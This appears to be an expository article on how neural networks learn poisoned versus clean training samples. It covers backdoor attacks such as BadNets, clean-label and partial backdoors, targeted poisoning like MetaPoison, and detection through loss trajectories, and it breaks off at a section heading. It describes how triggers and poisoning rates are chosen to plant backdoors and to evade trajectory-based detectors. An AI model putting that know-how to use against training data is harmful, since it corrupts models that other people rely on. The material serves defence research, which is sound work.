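# Why poisoned training samples are learned differently from clean samples over the course of training

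## Poisoned data, training epochs and the quantities that track learning

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model misbehaves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Research has since moved largely to neural networks that classify images.

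CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker picks 500 of them from the nine classes other than "bird", pastes a black-and-white patch of three by three pixels into a corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". The victim unknowingly trains a network on the whole set. The attacker hopes the network will learn a backdoor, a rule that makes it answer "bird" whenever the patch is present and behave normally otherwise. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced attacks of this kind. The patch is called the trigger, the 500 altered photographs are poisoned samples, and the other 49,500 are clean samples. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, here 1%.

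The network may treat those 500 pictures differently in epoch 1, epoch 5 and epoch 100, where an epoch is one pass of training over the whole dataset. It might pick up the patch within the first few hundred updates, because the patch is the easiest sign of a "bird" in the data. It might instead treat a patched horse as a horse with a wrong label, fail to predict that label for thirty epochs and then memorise that one picture. Or it might learn the patch rule early, and the rule might weaken later. Networks often learn backdoors first, but not always, and the exceptions are hard to understand without a clear definition of "learn" and a way to measure it.

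### Training on a mixture

A classifier turns an image into ten probabilities, one for each class, using many adjustable values called parameters. The cross-entropy loss on an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the example's label. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the loss is about 2.3. The loss falls to about 0.1 when the label's probability is 0.9 and rises to 4.6 when it is 0.01.

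Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter grew slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for every step would be slow, so in practice each step uses the average loss on a random batch of, say, 128 images. An epoch is then 391 steps. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a batch contains 1.3 poisoned images on average, and a little more than a quarter of batches contain none.

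Some training examples affect an update more than others. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the network's raw class scores is proportional to the residual, which is one minus the probability the network assigns to the example's label. At the start of training, every image has a residual of about 0.9, poisoned or not. If the network later recognises horses but still ignores the patch, an ordinary horse might have a probability of 0.95 on its label and a residual of 0.05. A patched horse labelled "bird" might have a probability of 0.01 and a residual of 0.99, so its gradient is about twenty times as large. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) bases the design of its attack on the fact that inputs the model handles badly get more weight in each update and so have a larger effect on the trained model.

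The loss over the whole training set splits into two parts. Write θ for the parameters, ρ for the poisoning rate, C(θ) for the average loss on the clean samples and P(θ) for the average loss on the poisoned ones. Then

L(θ) = (1 − ρ) · C(θ) + ρ · P(θ)

In the bird example the weights are 0.99 and 0.01. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) describes the data with the same mixture. The attacker poisons each example with probability ρ, adding a fixed vector to the input and setting the label to the target class. The length of that vector is one measure of trigger strength, the size of the change that the trigger makes to the input. Turner and colleagues control trigger strength more directly, by choosing how much the patch shifts the brightness of the pixels beneath it.

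*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) describes training on poisoned data as one network learning two tasks at once, a clean task and a backdoor task. It writes the loss as the sum of the average losses on the two tasks, without weighting each by its share of the data. This works as an illustration, but taken literally it would make 500 poisoned images count as much as 49,500 clean ones. The speed at which the poisoned images are learned is puzzling because their weight in the actual loss is so small.

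The two tasks compete because they share the same parameters, and each step moves those parameters in a single direction, the weighted sum of the descent directions for the clean and poisoned parts of the data. A step lowers both losses when these directions agree, but lowers one and raises the other when they conflict. The clean part has a hundred times more weight, but gradient sizes change during training, and large enough residuals on the poisoned samples, relative to the clean ones, can make up for their small share of the data.

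The conflict is also uneven within a single image. A patched horse labelled "bird" pushes the network to associate both horse-like shapes and the patch with "bird". More than 4,900 clean horses counteract the first association, but almost nothing counteracts the second, because ordinary photographs do not carry the patch. Wang and colleagues point out that a sufficiently expressive model can therefore learn both the clean task and the backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) takes this argument to its extreme, where the best model for the mixture differs from the best clean model only at the poisoned sample itself. For a flexible network, much of the interest therefore lies in the order in which it learns the two tasks.

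### Kinds of poisoning

The patched birds are an attempt at a universal backdoor, one that works on any input. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) call such backdoors source-agnostic and give the example of a face-recognition system that takes anyone in a certain odd pair of sunglasses for an authorised person. A partial backdoor works only on inputs from source classes that the attacker chose. In their example, the trigger makes the system identify one crooked administrator as the chief executive, but the system still correctly identifies anybody else who presents it. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), the idea of a "partial" backdoor first appeared in the work on Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for detecting backdoors.

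A partial backdoor uses two kinds of altered image. *CASSOCK* (2022) describes an attack that stamps a transparent trigger on some planes and relabels them as horses, and stamps an opaque trigger on some dogs but leaves them labelled as dogs. The dogs are cover samples, which stop the trigger alone from predicting the label, so the network has to learn the combination of trigger and plane. Both groups count as poisoned samples because the attacker altered them, but only the planes carry a false label. A loss curve averaged over both groups therefore combines two quite different learning tasks.

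Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes labels, regardless of the attack's goal. Labeling a patched horse "bird" is dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the label stays correct, which suits an attacker who can supply data but does not label it. NIST's example is malware classification, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the label.

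A backdoor is harder to plant when the poisoned images keep their correct labels. If the attacker only pastes the patch onto photos of birds, the network can recognise the birds by their wings and beaks without relying on the patch. Turner and colleagues therefore degrade the birds before adding the patch. One of their methods uses an image generator to blend the picture slightly towards another class. The other adds a small perturbation, computed to raise the loss of a separately trained model. A person still sees a bird, but the network relies more on the patch because the bird is harder to recognise.

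Targeted poisoning aims to change the prediction on one or a few specific test inputs, without using a trigger. An attacker who controls the labels can simply insert the target with the wrong label, as NIST notes, so most research on targeted attacks assumes clean labels. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) starts with a target, such as a photograph of an airplane, and a base image, such as a frog. It then searches for an image whose pixels are close to the frog's but whose representation in the network's second-to-last layer is close to the airplane's. A person correctly labels this image "frog". When the network trains on it, the adjustment that moves the image into the frog class may move the airplane there too.

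In availability poisoning, the attacker alters most or all of a training set so that any model trained on it does badly on clean test data. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) add faint noise to each training image, at most 8 parts in 255 per pixel value, computed to lower the training loss. The "attacker" here may be a person protecting their own photographs from use without permission. In the formula above, ρ approaches 1 and the clean part of the loss disappears. The real content and the noise then compete within each image to influence what the model learns.

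### What one can measure

The most direct record of how a network learns an example is the example's loss trajectory. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the vector of the example's losses under the parameters at successive epochs, so that the distance between two examples' trajectories can be computed. The loss is measured against the label in the dataset, so for a patched horse labelled "bird" it is low when the network answers "bird". Published curves usually average over a group of examples, and an average near zero can hide a few dozen poisoned images whose loss is still high.

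Training accuracy per group is a cruder measure. It is the share of samples in each group, poisoned or clean, for which the network's most probable class matches the label in the dataset. Experimenters can compute it because they planted the poison and know which samples are poisoned. A defender with a suspicious dataset has only the trajectories of individual samples and must guess which group each sample belongs to.

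In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) define a learning event as the network going from misclassifying a training example to classifying it correctly, and a forgetting event as the reverse. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it and never misclassifies it again. Checking every example after every update would take too much computation, so they check an example only when it appears in a batch, which makes their count a lower bound on the number of forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs only when the predicted class becomes wrong, so a horse image with a trigger patch and the label "bird" is not forgotten if its probability of "bird" drops from 0.99 to 0.6, even though its loss rises about fiftyfold.

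The attack success rate is measured on new inputs, whereas the quantities above all concern the training examples. Turner and colleagues define it as the share of test examples from outside the target class that the network assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. In the bird example, one would paste the patch onto the 9,000 test images that are not birds and calculate the share classified as birds. Images of birds are excluded because classifying a patched bird as a bird does not show that the trigger worked. Even a clean network has a rate above zero, since it mistakes some cats for birds.

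The other kinds of poisoning need other yardsticks:

- For a partial backdoor one needs the rate on the source classes together with the rate on all the others, where the attacker wants it low.
- Targeted poisoning either changes the chosen prediction or does not, so a rate exists only over repeated attacks. In one experiment Shafahi and colleagues trained 1,099 times, each time with a different target image.
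- For availability poisoning the measure is accuracy on clean test data, and the attacker wants it low.

Influence is the change in a network's loss or output on one input caused by training on a given example. For instance, one can measure how much a single training step on a patched horse raises the probability of "bird" for a patched truck the network has never seen. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) add up the reductions in loss on the input each time the example is used in training. The total can be positive or negative, because an update on one example may lower or raise the loss on another (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). An example's influence on its own loss is called self-influence.

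An older definition of influence compares the original model with one retrained from the start without the example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) classes this approach as retraining-based and the other as gradient-based. The two can disagree badly on poisoned data. If one of the 500 patched pictures is removed, the model still learns the rule from the other 499, so the retrained model hardly differs and that picture's measured influence is near zero. Garima and colleagues make this objection about copies and near copies in general. Retraining-based methods can address it by measuring group influence, the effect of a whole set of examples together, which Hammoudeh and Lowd report can be much larger than the sum of the individual effects. They also warn that an influence score depends on the architecture, the rest of the training set and even the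 random seed.

### Fitting, attack success and persistence

People who say that a network "learns the poison quickly" may mean that its loss on the poisoned training samples falls early. This is fitting, and it is measured by loss trajectories and training accuracy. Or they may mean that the trigger soon works on images outside the training set, which can be established only by recording the attack success rate during training.

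A network can fit poisoned samples without the attack succeeding. A large network can memorise 500 patched pictures individually, using details such as the shape of a horse or the background behind a truck, and still not respond to the patch in a new picture. This happens even more easily with clean labels, because the network can fit a patched bird by recognising the bird. In targeted poisoning, fitting and attack success are measured on different images, since the poisoned frog is in the training set and the target airplane is not. As Shafahi and colleagues remark, training optimises the network to classify the frog correctly but does not optimise its output on the airplane. The frog's loss trajectory could therefore look ordinary whether or not the network ends up classifying the airplane as a frog.

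A backdoor can also work before the loss on the poisoned samples is near zero. The patch rule may be strong enough to make the model classify most new patched pictures as "bird" while some poisoned training images still have a high loss, perhaps because the rest of the image strongly indicates another class. A defender who waits for the loss curve to flatten may therefore wait too long.

Persistence is how long the effect lasts, and it can also be measured in two ways. The first is to track the attack success rate during an ordinary run. The poisoned samples return in every epoch, so a rate that holds up from epoch 5 to epoch 100 may only show that the network keeps relearning the rule. The second, harder test removes the poisoned samples and continues training on clean data. Gu and colleagues ran such a test when they retrained a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on Swedish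 ones and checked whether the old trigger still lowered its accuracy. After the removal, ρ is zero and no gradient maintains the rule. But clean images seldom contain the trigger, so there is little direct pressure against the rule either, and whether it survives depends on how much the clean task disturbs the parameters that carry it. Two backdoors with identical loss trajectories up to the last poisoned batch could therefore last for very different lengths of time after it.

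## Loss curves of poisoned and clean images

Much of the belief that networks learn backdoors quickly comes from one set of loss curves, which Li and colleagues published in 2021. They made nine poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, each with 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack, and trained a small image classifier, WideResNet-16-1, on each version. They plotted the average loss separately for poisoned and clean images. They turned off data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting, cropping or mirroring each training image every time it is used, because augmentation weakens backdoors.

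With all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones in the first few epochs. For six of the nine, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, or fewer than 800 updates at 128 images per batch. The table orders the attacks by their success rate on new images.

| Attack | What the attacker adds | Attack success rate | Poisoned loss almost zero after two epochs |
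|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | a small grid-like patch | 100% | yes |
| Trojan | a watermark-like pattern | 100% | yes |
| Blend | random pixels mixed into the whole image | 100% | yes |
| Dynamic | a pattern that differs from image to image | 100% | yes |
| CL (clean-label) | a grid patch plus adversarial noise, label left correct | 99.83% | yes |
| DFST | a change of image style | 99.76% | yes |
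| SIG | sinusoidal stripes, label left correct | 99.46% | no |
| LBA | an optimised pattern | 99.13% | no |
| FC (feature collision) | optimised changes to the image | 88.52% | no |

Li and colleagues concluded that the stronger an attack is, the faster the network fits its samples. In one experiment, they kept the BadNets patch and changed only the poisoning rate. The loss on the patched images fell faster at 5% than at 1%, and faster still at 10%. The table provides weaker evidence. The three slow attacks have the lowest success rates, but eight of the nine rates lie within one percentage point of each other, so only feature collision is clearly weaker. Feature collision also differs from the other attacks because Shafahi and colleagues designed it to change the prediction on a single test image, without any trigger.

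Their explanation is that the backdoor task is easier. Ordinary datasets contain difficult images that a network needs several epochs to fit. The attacker adds one explicit link between a pattern and a class, and that link fits every poisoned image. Li and colleagues also argue that a trigger has to be easy to learn, because otherwise the attack would fail or need far more poisoned data. This implies that a backdoor the network learns slowly should be weak, which later measurements contradict.

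The head start was also short. Li and colleagues trained a network normally on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, with 10% of the images poisoned by BadNets, then examined the 1% of training images with the lowest loss. Of these, 26% were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from a random draw. The network had by then fitted many of the clean images as well, so a low loss was only a weak sign that an image was poisoned. The figure was 21% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs. It stayed high only on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, at 89%.

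Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, repeated part of this experiment with BadNets and SIG, using the same network, dataset and poisoning rate. They recorded training accuracy instead of loss, and for both attacks it was higher on the poisoned images early in training. This makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke, but it does not show whether the effect holds for other networks, datasets or poisoning rates.

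Li and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Yanyao Shen and Sujay Sanghavi found the opposite, that networks are more accurate on the clean samples early in training. The paper was about trimmed loss minimisation, a way of training that repeatedly drops the examples with the highest loss. Li and colleagues answered that its backdoors were only simple BadNets attacks. This reply is a little awkward, because the loss on BadNets samples also fell quickly in their own experiments. The next group of researchers found that networks learn BadNets samples slowly.

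### Small patches and augmentation

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a common test bed for 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences. It includes loss curves for three attacks, BadNets, SIG and Blended, on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18 network. Blended mixes a second picture faintly into the whole training image. The experiments varied the poisoning rate and, for SIG and Blended, the trigger strength, which is the amplitude of SIG's stripes or the second picture's share of Blended's mix.

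Most of the curves matched those of Li and colleagues. The poisoned loss fell faster than the clean loss, and the gap widened as the poisoning rate or the trigger strength increased. The exception was BadNets, where in some runs the loss fell more slowly on the patched images than on the clean ones, yet the trained network still classified most patched test images as the attacker's class. Li and colleagues had thought that an attack learned this slowly could be this effective only at a much higher poisoning rate.

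Wu and colleagues suggest that augmentation is the cause, because it often damages or removes a small patch. A standard recipe for CIFAR-10 makes this plausible. It adds a margin of four pixels on every side, cuts out a 32-by-32 window, the original image size, at a random position, and mirrors the result half the time. If the three-by-three patch from the bird example sits right in the corner, only five of the nine possible window positions in each direction keep its full extent. The whole patch therefore survives in 25 of 81 cases (31%), and none of its pixels remain in 32 of 81 (about 40%).

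When cropping removes the patch, a horse labelled "bird" is just a mislabelled horse. The network can lower its loss on that image only by memorising it or by getting worse at recognising horses. When the patch survives, mirroring moves it to the opposite corner half the time, so the network has to learn it in two places. A pattern that covers the whole image loses only a strip at the edge, and a patch placed a few pixels further in would also be cropped out less often. The size of the effect therefore depends on details that papers often treat as unimportant.

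Wu and colleagues offer this only as a possible reason. A direct test would train the same network on the same patched images with and without augmentation, then compare the two poisoned loss curves. Li and colleagues' BadNets run is close to the half of that test without augmentation, and the patched images were learned quickly. But it also used a different network, so comparing the existing runs can't show whether augmentation caused the difference.

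Wu and colleagues also counted forgetting events during training with the Blended attack, checking once per epoch whether the network had lost any sample it had already fitted. The share of poisoned samples that the network forgot fell as the poisoning rate rose and as the trigger became stronger. It was lower than the share for clean samples only when both the rate and the trigger strength were high enough, and otherwise it was higher.

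The average loss could fall slowly because the network has not yet learned some samples, or because it learns samples and then forgets them. The forgetting counts fit the loss curves and suggest that forgetting causes at least part of the slowness in the weak Blended attacks. Wu and colleagues did not report such counts for BadNets, but augmentation should produce the same pattern there, because an image that shows the patch in one epoch may not show it in the next.

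### The same trigger at different poisoning rates

Alex and colleagues recorded average loss trajectories for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, each in its own 50-epoch run. Two add a four-pixel patch or a single pixel in the corner. Three blend random noise, a pattern of dimples or sinusoidal stripes over the image. Another adds a pattern to the image's frequencies, and the last, Narcissus, uses a trigger the attacker optimises in advance. The average poisoned trajectory looked different from the clean one for every attack, but the network learned some attacks faster than clean data and others more slowly.

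These researchers switched off augmentation while their method recorded losses. Augmentation therefore cannot be the whole reason for slow learning, even if it is the reason in the BadNets runs of Wu and colleagues. Most of the attacks altered only 1% of the images, a tenth of the rate Li and colleagues used, and Narcissus altered only 25 images. The triggers were also faint. The random noise made up 7.5% of the blended image and the dimples 2.5%, compared with 20% for the second picture in the Blended runs where Wu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate.

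Alex and colleagues found that images with blended random noise were substantially harder to learn than ordinary training images at a low poisoning rate, but easier to learn at a sufficiently high rate. The noise and the labelling rule were the same in these runs, so how quickly a trigger is learned depends on the poisoning rate and is not a fixed property of the trigger.

A rough explanation is that the link from the noise to the wrong label gets more updates when more images are poisoned. Suppose only a few horse images carry the noise and the label "bird". Nearly every batch contains ordinary horses, which strengthen the link from horse shapes to "horse", but few batches strengthen the link from the noise to "bird". The network soon recognises the noisy horses as horses, so their loss is high. With ten times as many noisy images, the link from the noise to "bird" gets ten times as many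 updates and can become strong before the network has learned much about horses. The loss then falls on all the noisy images at once, including those the network has not yet seen in the current epoch.

At some poisoning rate in between, the average poisoned curve must therefore lie close to the clean one for much of training. Alex and colleagues see this as a weakness of their detection method, which looks for unusual trajectories. An attacker who can inspect the dataset could choose the trigger and the rate so that the loss curves of the poisoned images follow those of the clean ones.

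They also point out that researchers had held two opposite views of backdoors. Some saw the trigger as the strongest feature in the data and expected the network to learn it first, while others saw poisoned samples as anomalies that conflict with natural image features and expected the network to learn them late. Each view fits some attacks. A strong trigger on thousands of images behaves like a strong feature, and a faint one on a few dozen behaves more like a labelling error.

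All of these measurements come from supervised training, where the network learns from labels. Alex and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Changjiang Li and others on contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels by comparing altered copies of images. In that study, learning progressed much more similarly for clean and backdoored samples.

### Partial backdoors and very rare poison

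*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared a universal backdoor with a partial one, using CIFAR-10, VGG16 and a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger for both. With the universal backdoor, the average poisoned loss was lower than the average clean loss throughout training, but with the partial backdoor the two curves overlapped and the poisoned loss was often higher.

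The partial backdoor is harder for the network to learn. In the main experiment of Gao and colleagues, 1% of the training images were airplanes with the white square and the label "automobile". Another 2% were cover samples, which were images from other classes with the square and their correct labels. Two out of three images with the square were therefore labelled correctly, so the square alone was a poor predictor of the false label. An airplane shape alone was also a poor predictor, because about nine out of ten airplanes in the training set were labelled "airplane". Only the combination predicted the false label, and the network could not use it until it could tell airplanes from other things.

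The head start disappears because the backdoor now depends on part of the clean task, recognising airplanes. A network can detect a white square almost from the first updates, but it takes epochs to recognise airplanes. In the end, the attack still worked on 96.5% of airplanes with the square, while the square made the network classify only 2.3% of other images as automobiles.

Until the network converged at around epoch 50, the poisoned loss also varied more within an epoch than in the universal case. After that it varied less. Gao and colleagues count the cover samples separately from the poisoned ones, so their poisoned curve presumably includes only the relabelled airplanes.

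Narcissus gave the clearest case of slow learning. Gao and colleagues added its optimised trigger to 25 CIFAR-10 images (0.05% of the dataset), left the labels correct, and trained a ResNet18 for 400 epochs. The average loss on those 25 images stayed above the average clean loss throughout training, but the finished network classified 98% of test images with the trigger as the attacker's class.

That result rules out the simplest version of the easy-task explanation. If a backdoor always worked by giving the network an easy way to fit the poisoned images, their loss should be low once the trigger works reliably. Here the trigger worked on nearly every new image, yet the poisoned training images remained harder to fit than average. The attacker may use a stronger trigger at test time than in training, as other clean-label attacks do, but Gao and colleagues do not give this as a reason. They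 also used batches of only four images. A poisoned image appeared about once in 500 updates and made up a quarter of its batch. It is unknown how much this unusual setting affected the loss curve.

Gao and colleagues also found that poisoned and clean trajectories differ most after the network has converged. This is compatible with the result of Li and colleagues, whose lowest-loss images at epoch 20 were mostly clean. Li and colleagues ranked images by their loss at a single point in training, while Gao and colleagues compared how the loss changed over many late epochs, when the differences are small in absolute terms but large relative to the losses. For example, a loss that stays at 0.001 and one that moves between 0.001 and 0.05 would both rank as low, but their trajectories over thirty epochs would be very different. When Gao and colleagues gave their detector only the late part of each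 trajectory, it found 96% of the Narcissus images, against 84% with the full trajectory, and wrongly flagged fewer clean images.

### Training curves under targeted poisoning

In targeted poisoning, the network has no trigger to learn. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) introduced a clean-label attack of this kind that works even when the victim trains a network from scratch. They slightly altered photographs of dogs, keeping the label "dog", so that the trained network would classify one particular photograph of a bird as a dog. To find the alterations, they simulated two steps of training on the altered photographs, measured how the prediction for the bird shifted, and adjusted the photographs accordingly. They repeated this across 24 networks at different stages of training, so that the photographs would work at any epoch.

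They then trained 72 networks on clean CIFAR-10, 72 on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the training set poisoned, and 72 with 5% poisoned, each from a different random start. Training accuracy rose at the same rate in all three groups and reached 100% after about 50 epochs. Accuracy on held-out images levelled off at about 80% in all three. A victim who watches only these two curves cannot tell whether the dataset contains poison.

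Huang and colleagues measured the loss on the bird with a function that is negative when the network classifies it as a dog and positive when the network chooses another class. At the start, the loss was about the same for all 216 networks. Over training, it rose to around 12 in the clean group and fell to around −6 in the group with 5% poison, where nearly every network ended up classifying the bird as a dog. With 0.5% poison, it hovered around zero, and the attack succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The curves were jagged, as expected for a single image, but the three groups separated clearly. A victim would not see this separation without knowing which image the attacker had chosen.

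The effect on the target builds up gradually. In a related experiment with altered frogs and a target airplane, Huang and colleagues measured the loss on the airplane two updates after the network had trained on the frogs. Improving the alterations lowered this loss from about 9 to about 4, but never below zero, so two updates were not enough to flip the prediction. It flipped only because the network trained on the frogs again every epoch, and each time they moved it slightly in the same direction.

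Training accuracy covers the whole dataset, so these results can't establish that a network fits the altered dogs at the same speed as clean images. At 0.5% there are 250 altered dogs, and getting all of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. At 5% there are 2,500, half of all the dogs, so a long delay in learning them should have visibly lowered the curve, but a modest delay or lead would not have shown up. The same limit applies to backdoors. The 500 patched birds in the running example can change overall training accuracy by at most one point, however quickly the network learns them.

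### Explaining the disagreement

The experiments differ in so many ways that almost any of the differences could explain their conflicting results. It helps to identify which ones researchers have varied while holding the rest fixed.

The poisoning rate is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement between studies. Li and colleagues varied it for BadNets and Wu and colleagues for several attacks, and both found that poisoned samples were learned faster at higher rates. Alex and colleagues found that raising the rate can turn an attack that is learned slowly into one that is learned quickly. Wu and colleagues also varied only the trigger strength for Blended and SIG, and found that samples with stronger triggers were learned faster. Rate and strength together explain a good part of the disagreement, because Li and colleagues used 10% poison in their main experiment and the clearest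 cases of slow learning used far less.

Gao and colleagues' white-square experiment is the one good comparison for source classes, but it changes two things at once, because the partial backdoor both limits the false labels to airplanes and adds cover samples. A third run, with relabelled airplanes and no cover samples, would show which change slows learning. In that run, the square alone would perfectly predict "automobile", so the network would probably learn it quickly.

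There is less evidence on the size of a patch than on the strength of a blended pattern. Wu and colleagues varied the patch size of BadNets, but they reported its effect on the attack success rate, not on the loss curves. A larger patch should give the network a stronger signal and survive augmentation more often, so an experiment on size would need to run with and without augmentation to separate these effects.

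The effect of labels on learning speed is hard to judge. SIG and CL leave the labels correct, and their poisoned images were learned quickly in the experiments of Li and colleagues. Narcissus also leaves the labels correct, but its poisoned images were learned slowly. A clean-label attacker can alter only images of the target class, and each class makes up 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. If the 10% poisoning rate is a share of the whole dataset, SIG and CL put their trigger on every image of the target class. The network could then fit that class without learning what an airplane or a bird looks like. The comparison would be between one class with a trigger and nine without, which is closer to a fully altered dataset than to a few poisoned images among clean ones.

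A result from Wu and colleagues fits this reading. They applied the selection step of Li and colleagues' defence, which picks out the images with the lowest loss early in training, to a clean-label attack of the CL type. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 images it picked were poisoned, but at 5%, none were. At the lower rate, half of the target class still has no trigger, so the network has to learn the class in the ordinary way, and the poisoned images, which the attacker has deliberately made harder to recognise, no longer have the lowest loss. Nobody in these studies compared correct and false labels with the same trigger on the same number of images, so the effect of the label itself is still unknown.

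The choice of network matters because poisoned images are learned "faster" only relative to clean images, and how fast a network learns clean images depends on its design and on the optimiser. The small WideResNet of Li and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, and the PreAct-ResNet18 of Wu and colleagues reached almost 94%. If a stronger network also fits clean images sooner, the same poisoned curve can lie below the clean curve in one paper and above it in another. Alex and colleagues used a third network, ResNet-50, with a different optimiser. In the published curves, the network changes along with the attack, the dataset or the training recipe, so we cannot tell from them how much of the disagreement comes from the network.

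Average loss curves hide the variation within each group and exaggerate the difference between poisoned and clean images. Gao and colleagues mapped the loss trajectories of individual images for a universal white-square backdoor at a 1% poisoning rate, placing similar trajectories close together. The average poisoned loss in that kind of attack was always lower than the average clean loss, but on the map the poisoned images were scattered among the clean ones. Many clean images are as easy to learn as a patched one, and some patched images are as hard as a difficult clean one.

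Some poisoned images are never learned, and the average loss can hide this. Gao and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, with WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole picture. Their detector missed 67 of these images, and after 120 epochs the network still did not assign the attacker's label to 40 of the 67. If each of those 40 had a loss of 5, they would add only 0.08 to the average over 2,500 images, and the curve would look as if the network had learned the whole group. But in a group of 25 Narcissus images, two with a loss of 5 would raise the average by 0.4, enough to lift it above the clean curve late in training even if the network had fitted the other 23 perfectly.

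## How poisoned samples compare with mislabelled, rare and out-of-distribution samples

Suppose that besides the 500 patched "birds", the dataset contains 500 unpatched photographs that a careless annotator labelled wrongly at random. In both groups, the label doesn't match the object in the picture. But the patched images all share a pattern that predicts one label, so an update that strengthens the link from the patch to "bird" lowers the loss on all 500. Learning the wrong label on a horse doesn't help the network predict the wrong label on a truck, so it has to memorise each randomly mislabelled image separately.

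### Why a shared pattern speeds up learning

A short calculation shows how large this difference can be. If m examples each have a gradient of length 1, and a training step subtracts a small multiple η of the sum of those gradients from the parameters, then to a first approximation the group's total loss falls by η times the squared length of the sum. When the gradients are all at right angles to each other, that squared length is m, so the loss on each example falls by η. When they all point the same way, it is m², so the loss on each example falls by mη. With 500 examples, the loss on each one therefore falls 500 times as much per step when the gradients point the same way.

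*Coherent Gradients* (2020) bases a theory of learning on this effect, in which the loss should fall faster the more the gradients of individual examples agree. In real groups of examples, the gradients agree only partly. For example, images of a horse and a truck with the same patch share the part of the gradient that comes from the patch, but not the part that comes from hooves or wheels.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) defines easy examples as those whose gradients align with the gradients of many others, so that most training steps help the model learn them. An example's difficulty therefore depends on the other examples in the training set. This fits the earlier finding that raising the poisoning rate can make a model quickly learn a trigger it would otherwise learn slowly, and it explains why slowly learned backdoors can resemble mislabelled data.

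Experiments with random labels support the other half of the explanation. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) describes a network that reached 100% accuracy on randomly labelled training images but only about 10% on test images. Its training began with a slow "hunting stage", which did not occur with true labels, in which the gradients of different images partly cancelled each other out.

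*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) splits the gradient into a part that depends on the labels and a part that does not. Early in training, images with shuffled labels contributed almost nothing to the label-dependent part, because their labels had no correlation with their content. The label of a patched image does correlate with the patch, so the image's contribution need not be close to zero.

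Wu and colleagues measured gradients under the Blended attack and found that they agreed much more among poisoned images than among clean ones, at every poisoning rate and trigger strength tested. They attribute this to the shared target class, which would produce some agreement even without a trigger. To separate the effect of the shared label from that of the trigger, one could mislabel a group of unpatched images all as "bird" and compare it with the patched group.

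### Mislabelled samples

Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Training Dynamics*, put false labels into Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, and recorded the probability the network gave each image's assigned label after every epoch. Mislabelled images had a lower mean probability and a higher variance than correctly labelled ones, especially in the second half of training. A detector they trained on these probabilities from CIFAR-100 also found mislabelled images in other datasets without retraining, so the pattern is fairly general.

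Prediction entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes, and is zero when one class has all the probability. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, tracked it on medical images, including photographs of skin lesions. Early in training, correctly labelled and mislabelled images had similar entropy. It then fell steadily for the correctly labelled images and stayed high for the mislabelled ones.

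High entropy alone does not prove that a label is wrong. In one comparison, a mole with the false label "melanoma" had almost the same entropy curve as a correctly labelled mole that was hard to recognise. The network's top prediction matched the label in some epochs for hard but correctly labelled images, but disagreed with it in most epochs for mislabelled ones. The researchers therefore add up entropy over the whole run, counting it as positive in epochs where prediction and label agree and negative where they disagree, which gives mislabelled images strongly negative totals.

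Those experiments included no triggers, but the likely result for a backdoor follows from the definitions. Once the network has learned to link the patch to the label "bird", it confidently predicts "bird" for a patched horse. Entropy is low and the prediction agrees with the label, just as for an easy clean image. If the network has not learned this link, it keeps predicting "horse", and the image behaves like any other mislabelled horse.

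*SEEP* (2024) found that backdoored text classifiers learned most poisoned texts easily, giving them a high mean probability on their assigned label, the opposite of what Jia and colleagues saw in mislabelled photographs. In part of the range of mean probabilities, though, poisoned and clean texts were mixed and could not be separated using the training record alone.

At very low poisoning rates, a method designed for label noise can also stop a backdoor. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) introduces a loss function that gradually reduces the network's ability to fit its training labels, so that it learns common patterns without later memorising exceptions. In a test on CIFAR-100 with 100 poisoned images (0.2%), a small local trigger worked almost every time after training with ordinary cross-entropy and never after training with the new loss. This suggests that the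 network learned the trigger late, when it memorises false labels. The evidence is indirect, because the test measured attack success, not the order in which the network learned the images.

### False labels that hide a rule

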